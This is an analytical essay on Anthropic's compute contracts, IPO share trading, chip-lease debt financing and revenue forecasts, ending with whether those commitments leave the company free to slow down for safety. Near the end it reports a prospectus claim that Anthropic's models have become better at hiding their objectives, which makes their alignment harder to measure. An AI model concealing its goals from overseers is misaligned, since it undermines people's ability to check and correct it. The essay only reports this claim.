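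The $26 billion is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than its size suggests. The buyers paid the same price as the public, but a company that profits from Anthropic's orders can afford to lose something on the shares. A chipmaker that earned 50 cents on every dollar of sales from Anthropic's growth, for example, might sensibly pay a price that a pension fund would refuse.

Suppliers are also likely to stop funding Anthropic when it most needs the money. A fall in demand for AI would reduce both their own sales and the value of their shares in Anthropic. Google's further $20 billion already depends partly on revenue targets, so a revenue shortfall could deprive Anthropic of the money it would need to cover that shortfall.

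Paffrath is less worried. He says Broadcom keeps about 55% of its revenue as profit and could cover its costs even if it were in effect giving chips to Anthropic. That is too generous, because Broadcom would recover none of its costs on chips that nobody paid for. The margin would still limit its loss. If Broadcom lent $42 billion for its own chips and got nothing back, it would lose about $19 billion in costs, plus the profit it had expected.

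### How the shares have traded

The share sale was larger than the 825 million shares offered in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, equivalent to about 980 million shares. Radar Digital's figure is $93.5 billion, 15% more, probably because it includes the banks' option to sell extra shares.

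Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. The shares lost another 8.5% on Friday and dropped below the offer price for the first time on Tuesday, 24 November. They touched $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The low was 34% below the first day's peak of $115.

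Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for Tuesday's fall. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) quotes one analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", but reports that the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive.

The fall in the share price is poor evidence that Anthropic has bought too much compute. Investors had known about the $900.9 billion since 10 November and still bought at $83, and nothing in the reports of the fall suggests that the contracts changed. The shares could also be overpriced while the commitments are affordable. To justify even a valuation much lower than $83 a share implies, PitchBook needed a range of 2030 revenue well above the $200 billion to $245 billion a year that would keep the compute bill at its recent share of revenue.

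A high share price wouldn't prove the critics wrong either. At $81.91 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.48 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Investors would pay the same for a company certain to be worth that much as for one with a 10% chance of failing and a 90% chance of being worth $1.64 trillion. The yield on Anthropic's junior debt is a better guide to the risk of failure, because those lenders gain nothing extra if the company does very well.

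## Who bears the loss if demand falls short

If Anthropic has more compute than its customers want, its shareholders lose first. The company has to keep paying for capacity it can't use, and its suppliers and lenders lose nothing unless it stops paying. With about $250 billion of cash, investments and credit, it could keep paying for years. The money from people who bought shares in November therefore protects the lenders.

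The three views of Anthropic's orders differ partly on how binding the contracts are. In his calculations, Amodei assumes that a company must still pay if it has ordered too much. The case for larger orders is stronger if Anthropic can cancel orders, rent out the capacity or find another use for it. Critics suspect that guarantees from suppliers have let Anthropic borrow more than lenders would otherwise have lent.

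### How the chips are financed

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, so most of the money had to come from others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme in its case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), with about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

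Broadcom (2026) announced the chip deal with Apollo and Blackstone on 9 June. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one deal, borrows the $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips.

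The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment they could sell after a default. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The debt has three layers.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
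| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom is providing a backstop, which means it will cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops making the payments it owes. Broadcom can then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, it pays the senior lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Because the senior debt is $30 billion, the cap would limit Broadcom's payment only if Anthropic defaulted with nearly all the debt outstanding and the racks were almost worthless.

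The gap between the A2 and B rates is the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to the A2 lenders, because part of it reflects A2's earlier repayment. On $24 billion, the gap is $660 million a year.

### What happens after a default

Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic stops paying when the SPV owes $20 billion of senior debt and $4 billion of junior debt. The racks sell for $14 billion. The senior lenders take all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $6 billion, and the junior lenders get nothing from the sale. The junior lenders might recover something from Anthropic in bankruptcy, but they would compete with its other creditors, probably including Broadcom, since a guarantor can usually try to reclaim what it has paid.

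If the racks had sold for $22 billion instead, the senior lenders would have been repaid in full without Broadcom's help, and the junior lenders would have got half their money back.

The price of used racks depends on their age and on whether Anthropic failed alone or along with the rest of the industry. The table below shows both effects under four simplifying assumptions. The SPV gets all its racks at once for $34.5 billion, and the rent repays every layer of debt evenly over five years. Racks lose 30% of their remaining value each year in a normal market, and they sell for half as much in an industry-wide slump.

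| Default at the end of | Senior debt left | Racks sell for (normal market) | Broadcom pays | Racks sell for (slump) | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $24.0 billion | $24.2 billion | Nothing | $12.1 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Year 2 | $18.0 billion | $16.9 billion | $1.1 billion | $8.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Year 3 | $12.0 billion | $11.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $5.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
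| Year 4 | $6.0 billion | $8.3 billion | Nothing | $4.1 billion | $1.9 billion |

Broadcom loses very little if only Anthropic fails, but up to about $12 billion if the whole industry does. The junior lenders get almost nothing back from the sale in the first three years in the normal market, and nothing in the slump.

Used TPUs may sell for less than even the normal prices. Almost any AI company can use a second-hand Nvidia GPU, but far fewer have software that runs well on Google's chips. Google is the natural buyer, and it can offer a low price if no one else bids.

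Some of this risk reaches ordinary savers. Apollo owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products, and Cape Fear Advisors lists Athene among the companies that disclose the SPV in their filings. As an insurer, Athene owes its customers what it promised even if an investment fails, so its own capital would normally absorb a loss first.

### The data centres

Five companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with 1.43 GW of critical IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. The sites range from 168 MW at Abernathy to 430 MW at Meridian Arc. The debt averages about $10.6 million per MW, roughly a third of the figure for the chips, so most of the borrowed money is in the chips, which lose value fastest.

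Fluidstack, a company that sets up and operates data centres for AI developers, rents these buildings from the project companies and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack would probably struggle to pay its own rent. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses in that case, on terms that vary by site.

At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf must finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one is ready, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt, although a large technology company backs both. Epoch AI suggests that lenders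 worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's support, which begins only when the lease does.

The TPUs from the June deal are going into Fluidstack sites, so if Anthropic defaulted, lenders might call on both backstops at once. Google would be in a better position than the other guarantor because it could take over a building with a power connection, full of chips it helped design, and run its own models there. This probably makes its guarantee cheaper than it looks, except in an industry-wide slump, when Google would have its own spare capacity.

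Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs five years longer than Anthropic's lease on the chips, so Fluidstack takes on some of the risk that the building will sit empty. Anthropic bears that risk itself in Kentucky, where it has a 20-year lease from TeraWulf.

US bankruptcy law would shift part of the loss on such a lease to the landlord. When a bankrupt tenant abandons a building, the landlord's claim for future rent is limited to the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years' rent. With 17 years left, the limit is about two and a half years' rent. The landlord would have to find a new tenant to make up the rest. No similar limit applies to equipment, and lawyers could argue over whether payments for power and services count as rent.

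### Getting rid of spare capacity

Long before defaulting, Anthropic would try to cut its bill, most easily by cancelling contracts. The first SpaceX contract let either side give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, so Anthropic could have left by early November 2026. The terms are now tighter. Cape Fear Advisors report that there are two agreements, and that neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. After the notice period, Anthropic could leave one by early April and the other by the end of May.

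At about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX between $10 billion and $16 billion in 2027 before leaving the two agreements, depending on how they split the fee. That is still a small part of the $120.5 billion ceiling. The compute it gave up would also be expensive. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the original $1.25 billion a month covered about 325,000 chips, which works out to roughly $5.27 per chip per hour, almost 30% above the April market price for a Blackwell chip. Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops.

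Cancellation would also work in an industry-wide slump, because it doesn't depend on finding another customer for the chips. SpaceX would bear the loss instead. In June it told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage" or used for its own models, but in a slump there would be no shortage to make redeployment easy.

PitchBook estimated that if SpaceX cancelled instead, an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. It made that estimate when the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. The cost would presumably be higher now that the contract is about two and a half times as large.

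Most of Anthropic's other ways out apply to later spending. Of the $213.8 billion of commitments that carried conditions or termination rights on 2 November, Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. That $4.3 billion can't include all of SpaceX's fees, which would be about $12 billion from June to September 2027 alone. Anthropic must either count those fees as firm commitments or leave them out of its total, so the $213.8 billion doesn't include everything it could escape.

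Some of the conditions would protect Anthropic more in an industry-wide slump than in a slump of its own, because they depend on whether suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda can raise money and secure buildings. If lenders lost confidence in AI generally, some of these suppliers would probably fail to meet the conditions, which would free Anthropic from contracts it no longer needed. If Anthropic alone lost customers, its suppliers might well get their financing and hold it to the contracts. Anthropic loses this protection once a supplier has met its conditions.

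Subletting would recover more of Anthropic's money if its customers had moved to a rival than if demand had fallen across the industry. Suppose Anthropic pays $10 billion a year for capacity it doesn't need. If OpenAI has taken its customers, OpenAI or its suppliers might rent the chips for $9 billion a year, and Anthropic would lose $1 billion a year. If demand has fallen everywhere, Anthropic might get $4 billion a year, or find no one to rent them. The newsvendor rule should therefore use the resale price in a slump, which could be far below the price during a shortage. Anthropic may also need consent from the companies it rents from, and a cloud provider has little reason to help a customer compete with it.

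Owners of older chips are more optimistic. In sponsored content in The Information, Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips still earn good returns well beyond their expected lives. CoreWeave borrows against such chips, so it needs lenders to believe this. He may well be right, but the prices he described come from a market short of computing power.

Anthropic can give spare chips to its researchers without anyone else's consent. In an industry-wide slump, this would still put the chips to use, but it wouldn't help pay for them.

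Giving idle chips to researchers can save money later, because they won't need new ones. How long the surplus lasts depends on growth. If Anthropic had 30% more capacity than it needed and its needs grew by 50% a year, it would fill the gap in about eight months. At 10% a year, it would take almost three years. So waiting works well if demand arrives late, the possibility Amodei stressed in February, but only if Anthropic has the cash to wait and can stop ordering more capacity in the meantime.

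### What the lenders' willingness proves

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading AI companies' computing power. Investors lent nearly $50 billion towards a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was small, and they arranged much of the lending before revenue jumped in 2026. As deals like this perform well, Epoch AI expects more lenders to join and later deals to become larger and cheaper.

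A larger deal followed on 26 October, when Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing for another SPV, which will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Chang (2026) reports that it covers about 1.5 GW of TPUs. That is about $42 billion a gigawatt, compared with at most $34.5 billion in June.

The financing also nearly fell through. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* cites reports by The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg that some of the banks had considered pulling out, because interest rates had risen and they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. The banks were still holding AI loans they had made earlier in the year. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million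 of bonds for a Lambda data centre in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield. The Journal also reported that Apollo had not finished reselling the debt from the June deal, which Apollo denied.

Broadcom backs a smaller share of the October deal than of the June deal. Senior debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, down from 87% in June. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the lease payments still owed. For example, if Anthropic defaulted owing $40 billion and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion.

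That leaves roughly $18 billion to $20 billion of junior debt without Broadcom's backing, at least four times as much as in June. This debt is the best evidence for Epoch AI's view, because its lenders are relying on Anthropic and the racks for repayment. But the lenders wanted a return of more than 10%, and the banks' announcement calls Blackstone's share, about half, the "committed portion", which suggests that the banks had not yet found lenders for the rest.

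Epoch AI's conclusion has held up, though raising the money has cost more and taken more effort. The cloud executives in The Information's sponsored article discussed the opposite claim, that capital is the real bottleneck. Elon Musk wrote on X on 25 October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. The next day's deal went through, but with the support of Broadcom, which has other businesses. Both claims can be right, because Anthropic can borrow through a supplier like Broadcom, while a small cloud company often can't.

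Lenders can offer a low rate even if the borrowing is unwise, because a senior lender only needs to get its money back and can get it from either Anthropic or Broadcom. Suppose lenders see a 20% chance that Anthropic defaults, and a 2% chance that Broadcom then fails to pay. Their chance of a loss is 0.4%, but Anthropic's shareholders still face the full 20% chance of default.

Broadcom's willingness to back the lease is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Broadcom profits on the chips. At the 55% margin that Paffrath cites for the whole company, it would earn $19 billion on the June deal. Its worst loss in the table above is $11.9 billion, so it would still be about $7 billion ahead after a default in a slump. Its margin on complete racks is probably lower, since it buys many of the parts, and at about 35% it would only break even. Even so, Broadcom could sensibly back a lease that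 Anthropic would regret signing.

Broadcom would be hurt more if it made the same promise on many more deals. In June it spoke of more than 20 GW by 2028 for companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the June price, 20 GW would require about $690 billion of debt, and backstops on the same terms would total about $580 billion. Broadcom would never be liable for that much at once, because customers would be paying down the early deals while it signed the later ones. But Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did many such deals in a short time, and an industry-wide slump would affect all of them at once.

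Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent through notes with 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Each $1 billion borrowed would grow to $1.54 billion after five years. If demand arrived a year or two late, the notes would let Anthropic keep paying rent until then. If it never arrived, they would delay the default and shift losses from the SPVs' lenders to Broadcom, whose loans would have paid off debt those lenders held.

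The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds from the October deal, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have promised a cap on the interest rate, so they will lose money if market rates rise too far before the sale. Investors will watch the sale as a test of demand for AI debt, but because Broadcom guarantees this part of the deal, a successful sale would mainly show that investors trust Broadcom.

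## How far revenue growth can be forecast

Anthropic's investors, lenders and suppliers will suffer these losses only if revenue falls well short of what the contracts require. Amodei thinks nobody can forecast revenue a year or two ahead well enough to rule out such a shortfall. People who favour larger orders reply that forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low, while critics point out that Anthropic's growth has already slowed.

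### Anthropic's revenue so far

| Period | Revenue earned | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $4 billion (July) |
| Full year 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | About $9 billion (end of December) |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $14 billion (February), over $30 billion (end of March) |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Over $47 billion (May) |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $71 billion (30 September) |
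| October 2026 | Not yet reported | About $81 billion (31 October) |

The latest annualised figure comes from the prospectus amendment of 10 November. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates the September figure and explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times one month's subscription fees. Willison (2026) quotes the same formula from a Reuters column in May, so the May and October figures are probably comparable. The method seems fair, since four times second-quarter earned revenue is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion announced in May.

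One good month can distort the run rate. If customers use Claude 10% more for four weeks and then go back to normal, the usage part of the run rate jumps by 10%, even though the year's usage fees rise by less than 1%. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic calculates the run rate from internal data that no outsider has verified.

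Annual comparisons hide the recent slowdown. Earned revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and in the third quarter of 2026 it was again about 12 times its level a year earlier. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown.

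Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, considers whether demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation, but leaves the question open. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker than its competitors'. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The 14% rise in October fits his explanation better than saturation, but it is only one month of data.

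Anthropic was also short of chips, so its revenue is a poor measure of demand. Revenue counts only the demand Anthropic could serve, a problem statisticians call censoring. Demand for Claude in 2026 was probably higher than revenue shows, which supports larger orders. But nobody knows how much higher, or whether customers would want several times as much capacity in 2028.

Most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about twelvefold, so if the two figures are comparable, those customers accounted for roughly three-quarters of the latest revenue.

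Ninefold annual growth can't last long. A customer that spends $10 million a year today would be spending $810 million after two more years at that rate, and about 250 customers already spend at least $10 million. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that resistance to AI costs could hurt Anthropic more than other AI companies because it depends heavily on business customers.

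### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anthropic has forecast its revenue well a few weeks ahead, but its forecasts for a year or more ahead have been much too low. In 2025 it told investors that annualised revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Revenue reached that level around the end of September 2026. In December 2025 Amodei predicted $20 billion to $50 billion by the end of 2026, and by October the figure was already more than 60% above the top of his range.

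The company forecast revenue much more accurately once a quarter was under way. Smalera (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that the company projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue was 6% higher, at $11.6 billion. Operating profit was $974 million, 74% above the projection, because a small difference in revenue can make a large difference to what is left after costs.

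Anthropic also told investors that annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Revenue almost certainly did, because the revenue earned in the third quarter works out at about $68 billion a year.

Computing capacity takes one to two years to arrive, so a forecast accurate to within 6% for the current quarter is little help in deciding how much to order. Over that longer period, Anthropic's forecasts have been wrong by enough to justify Amodei's caution. But they have all been too low, which is why other people want larger orders.

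Amodei's remark in May that Anthropic was growing at a pace that could make it 80 times as big in a year is the main exception. He was describing a pace, which is weaker than a forecast. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every quarter, which annualised revenue had just done. An 80-fold rise over the whole of 2026 would have taken it from $9 billion to about $720 billion. (The Next Web also mentions an 80-fold increase, but over two years.)

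By the end of October, annualised revenue was nine times its level at the start of the year. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, which now requires a rise of only another 11% by the end of December. The plan was a much better forecast than it seemed in the spring.

Even a correct forecast for December would not have prevented the shortages, because much of the growth came before April and Anthropic needed the chips then. It is also unclear how far Anthropic's orders allowed for tenfold growth, since Amodei said in February that they would not cover another tenfold rise. If he had ordered for $20 billion, the bottom of his December range, customers would have wanted at least four times as much as he planned to sell.

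Outside forecasters also underestimated revenue growth. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on 24 October 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. He found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

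Todd's review also casts some doubt on Amodei's claim that the technology is easier to predict than the revenue. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. His error was larger than the superforecasters' error on revenue.

This record gives some support to the case for larger orders, but less than the number of low forecasts suggests. The revenue forecasts were too low largely because businesses adopted AI agents, especially for programming, much faster than expected in early 2026. Because the misses largely share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. If forecasters raise their estimates after such a surprise, those estimates will be too high when growth slows.

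### OpenAI's plateau and the counting of partner sales

OpenAI's growth may have stopped suddenly, though the company says it is "rapidly growing". Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and its earned revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter. But at the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December.

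If Anthropic's growth stopped in the same way, the company would have $81 billion of revenue a year to cover contract payments averaging $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

Two months is a short time, though, and Anthropic seems to have had a period of slow growth too. Its run rate at the end of September was only about 5% above its third-quarter average, but it then rose 14% in October. OpenAI's figures are also rounded, so they might not show growth of a few per cent, though they would almost certainly show growth as fast as Anthropic's in October.

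Some of the apparent weakness at OpenAI comes from a change in how people counted its revenue. In September, press reports put its annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's does. Someone who compared September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would wrongly conclude that revenue had fallen by almost 30%.

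Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company passes $20 on to the model's maker. The maker could report the full $100 as revenue and $80 as costs, or report only its $20 share as revenue. Its profit before other costs is $20 either way. With these invented proportions, $25 billion of partner sales would explain OpenAI's $20 billion gap.

Under US accounting rules, whether a company reports the full value of a sale or only its share depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it. Two AI companies with different contracts can therefore count similar sales differently while both following the rules.

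Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models. Anthropic counts those sales in full, so its revenue is more fairly compared with OpenAI's $70 billion than with the usual figure of $50 billion. On that basis the two companies were almost level at the end of September, with Anthropic at $71 billion. In December 2025, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic passing OpenAI within a year was "maybe even the most likely world" (Fortune, 2026). He was right, but Anthropic led by only about $1 billion, compared with about $21 billion on the usual measure.

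Counting partner sales in full as revenue can also hide a loss of income. If a customer who spends $100 directly with Anthropic starts buying through a partner that keeps $20, Anthropic still reports $100 of revenue but has $20 less to spend on compute.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. That is about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that in the third quarter the compute bill rose to $9.9 billion and revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72. Dina cites TechCrunch's view that the fall was more likely a blip than a lasting problem.

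The ratio leaves out every cost except compute. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Excluding compute and the $2.0 billion of donation charges, staff, sales and all other costs came to about $5.6 billion, or a third of revenue. If those costs stay at a third of revenue, Anthropic needs about $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even.

Any money that partners keep also comes out of this revenue. For example, if 25% of Anthropic's sales went through partners that kept 20% of the price, 5% of its revenue would not be available for compute, and the second quarter's ratio would fall from 2.07 to 1.97.

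The ratio also includes research compute, which brings in no revenue until the new model is on sale. A company could raise its ratio for a few quarters by cutting research, but it could then lose customers to competitors with better models.

Finally, this figure is an average, and the return on additional compute can be much lower. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and the compute bill by $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of compute therefore came with about $1.26 of extra revenue, below the break-even ratio of 1.50. That return was unusually low because Anthropic was paying high short-term prices, some of the new chips may not have been in full use, and some were probably used for research. But if the return on additional compute stayed this low, faster revenue growth would not make the contracts affordable.

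### The revenue the contracts require

Anthropic has not published its payments for each year, so the largest annual total can only be estimated. Scheduled payments come to $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 and $380.9 billion for the following 39 months. If they rise in a straight line through both periods, they are largest in 2030, at about $142 billion. The table below also assumes that the contracts make up the whole compute bill that year, and it measures revenue growth from the $81 billion run rate to the middle of 2030.

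| Revenue per dollar of compute | Revenue needed | Yearly growth if the heaviest year is 2030 | Yearly growth if it is 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 (second quarter of 2026) | $294 billion | 42% | 113% |
| 1.72 (third quarter of 2026) | $244 billion | 35% | 91% |
| 1.50 (break-even) | $213 billion | 30% | 76% |

At a lower ratio, Anthropic needs less revenue to pay for its compute but keeps a smaller share of that revenue for other costs and profit. The 2028 column uses the same $142 billion bill. Payments could well peak in 2028, because the SpaceX contracts end in 2029. In that case, Anthropic would have to grow more than twice as fast.

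Any of these growth rates would be a sharp slowdown. At October's rate of 14% a month, annualised revenue would pass $244 billion in under nine months. Anthropic can therefore afford the contracts if growth slows gradually, but might not be able to if it slows quickly.

Small differences in how quickly growth slows matter a great deal. Suppose the quarterly growth rate, 47% in the third quarter of 2026, falls by the same proportion every quarter. If that proportion is 25%, for example, the rate is 35% in the fourth quarter and 26% in the first quarter of 2027.

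| Each quarter, the growth rate shrinks by | Revenue in 2028 | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | $85 billion | $85 billion |
| Half | $104 billion | $105 billion |
| A quarter | $207 billion | $240 billion |
| A fifth | $263 billion | $351 billion |

Growth did shrink by about two-thirds between the second and third quarters, but October's revenue was too high to fit that path unless sales fall in November and December. If sales stay roughly level after October, they will fit the second row. If they grow as much in November as they did in October, they will fit the third. Revenue in the third row would almost pay for $142 billion of compute in 2030 at the ratio of 1.72. In 2028, it would fall just short of breaking even on the same bill.

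Only the last row reaches the $345 billion to $450 billion of 2030 revenue that PitchBook thought Anthropic would need to justify its valuation in May. But the last two rows differ by only a few percentage points of growth each quarter. Two or three quarters of results aren't enough to tell them apart, particularly when a chip shortage is holding back sales.

Williams argues that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending. That is right if revenue alone has to cover the payments as they fall due, but Anthropic can also draw on the money it has raised. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them, which adds about $12 billion to its roughly $250 billion of other cash, investments and credit.

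That money would be enough to get Anthropic through a fairly severe slowdown. In the second row, where revenue levels off at about $105 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $434 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Its cash and credit would bring the total to almost $700 billion. After spending $452 billion on the contracts and about $116 billion on other costs, excluding taxes, interest and pay in shares, it would still have roughly $130 billion.

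Anthropic would have that much left only if it stopped signing new contracts. Each new order placed while growth looks strong would leave it with less if growth then stopped. Most of the payments due after 2030 are probably for buildings and power, so Anthropic would also have to pay for replacement chips in the early 2030s.

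## Whether the contracts leave Anthropic free to slow down for safety

Anthropic's revenue could also fall short if the company chooses to hold a model back. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on 19 November, before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq, Amodei said the company would pace the training and release of its models and take "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. He said neither business nor political pressure would change this. But Anthropic has $70.7 billion of contract payments due by the end of September 2027, and it owes most of that money whether or not it has a new model to sell.

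### Why waiting may cost more than it used to

A new model attracts customers, so delaying it lowers revenue. If Anthropic paid only for the compute it used, a delay would also lower its costs, but a minimum payment stays the same. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. A delay that lost $1 billion of sales would reduce profit by about $420 million if that spending rose and fell with sales, and by the full $1 billion if the spending were fixed and the chips stood idle. The real difference is smaller, because some of the compute goes to research, which wouldn't shrink with sales.

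The share sale adds to the pressure. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then have reason to push back. A fall in the price would also hurt Anthropic's 5,300 employees, who hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. That is an average of $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the seven founders' shares. Either way, a 10% fall would cost the average employee more than $1 million on paper. Employees could sell only a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth still depends on the share price.

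Anthropic warns in its prospectus that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, bring forward debt repayments and put its access to computing power at risk (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company also says that its success depends on having the best models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

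Safety checks may also get slower. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says its models increasingly carry out its safety research and have become better at hiding their objectives. As a result, Anthropic says, it may become less able to measure how well the models follow its intentions. It might then need longer delays just as each month of delay becomes more expensive.

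### Driving at 90 miles an hour

The dispute over Anthropic's pace became much more public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

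Hubinger's answer makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. But Coxon was objecting to a race between companies. The contracts can make that race harder to leave, but Anthropic would be racing even if it rented all its chips by the month.

Days later Amodei called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. He also published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, with independent evaluators working inside AI companies. But Anthropic kept signing larger contracts with Google and SpaceX through the autumn.

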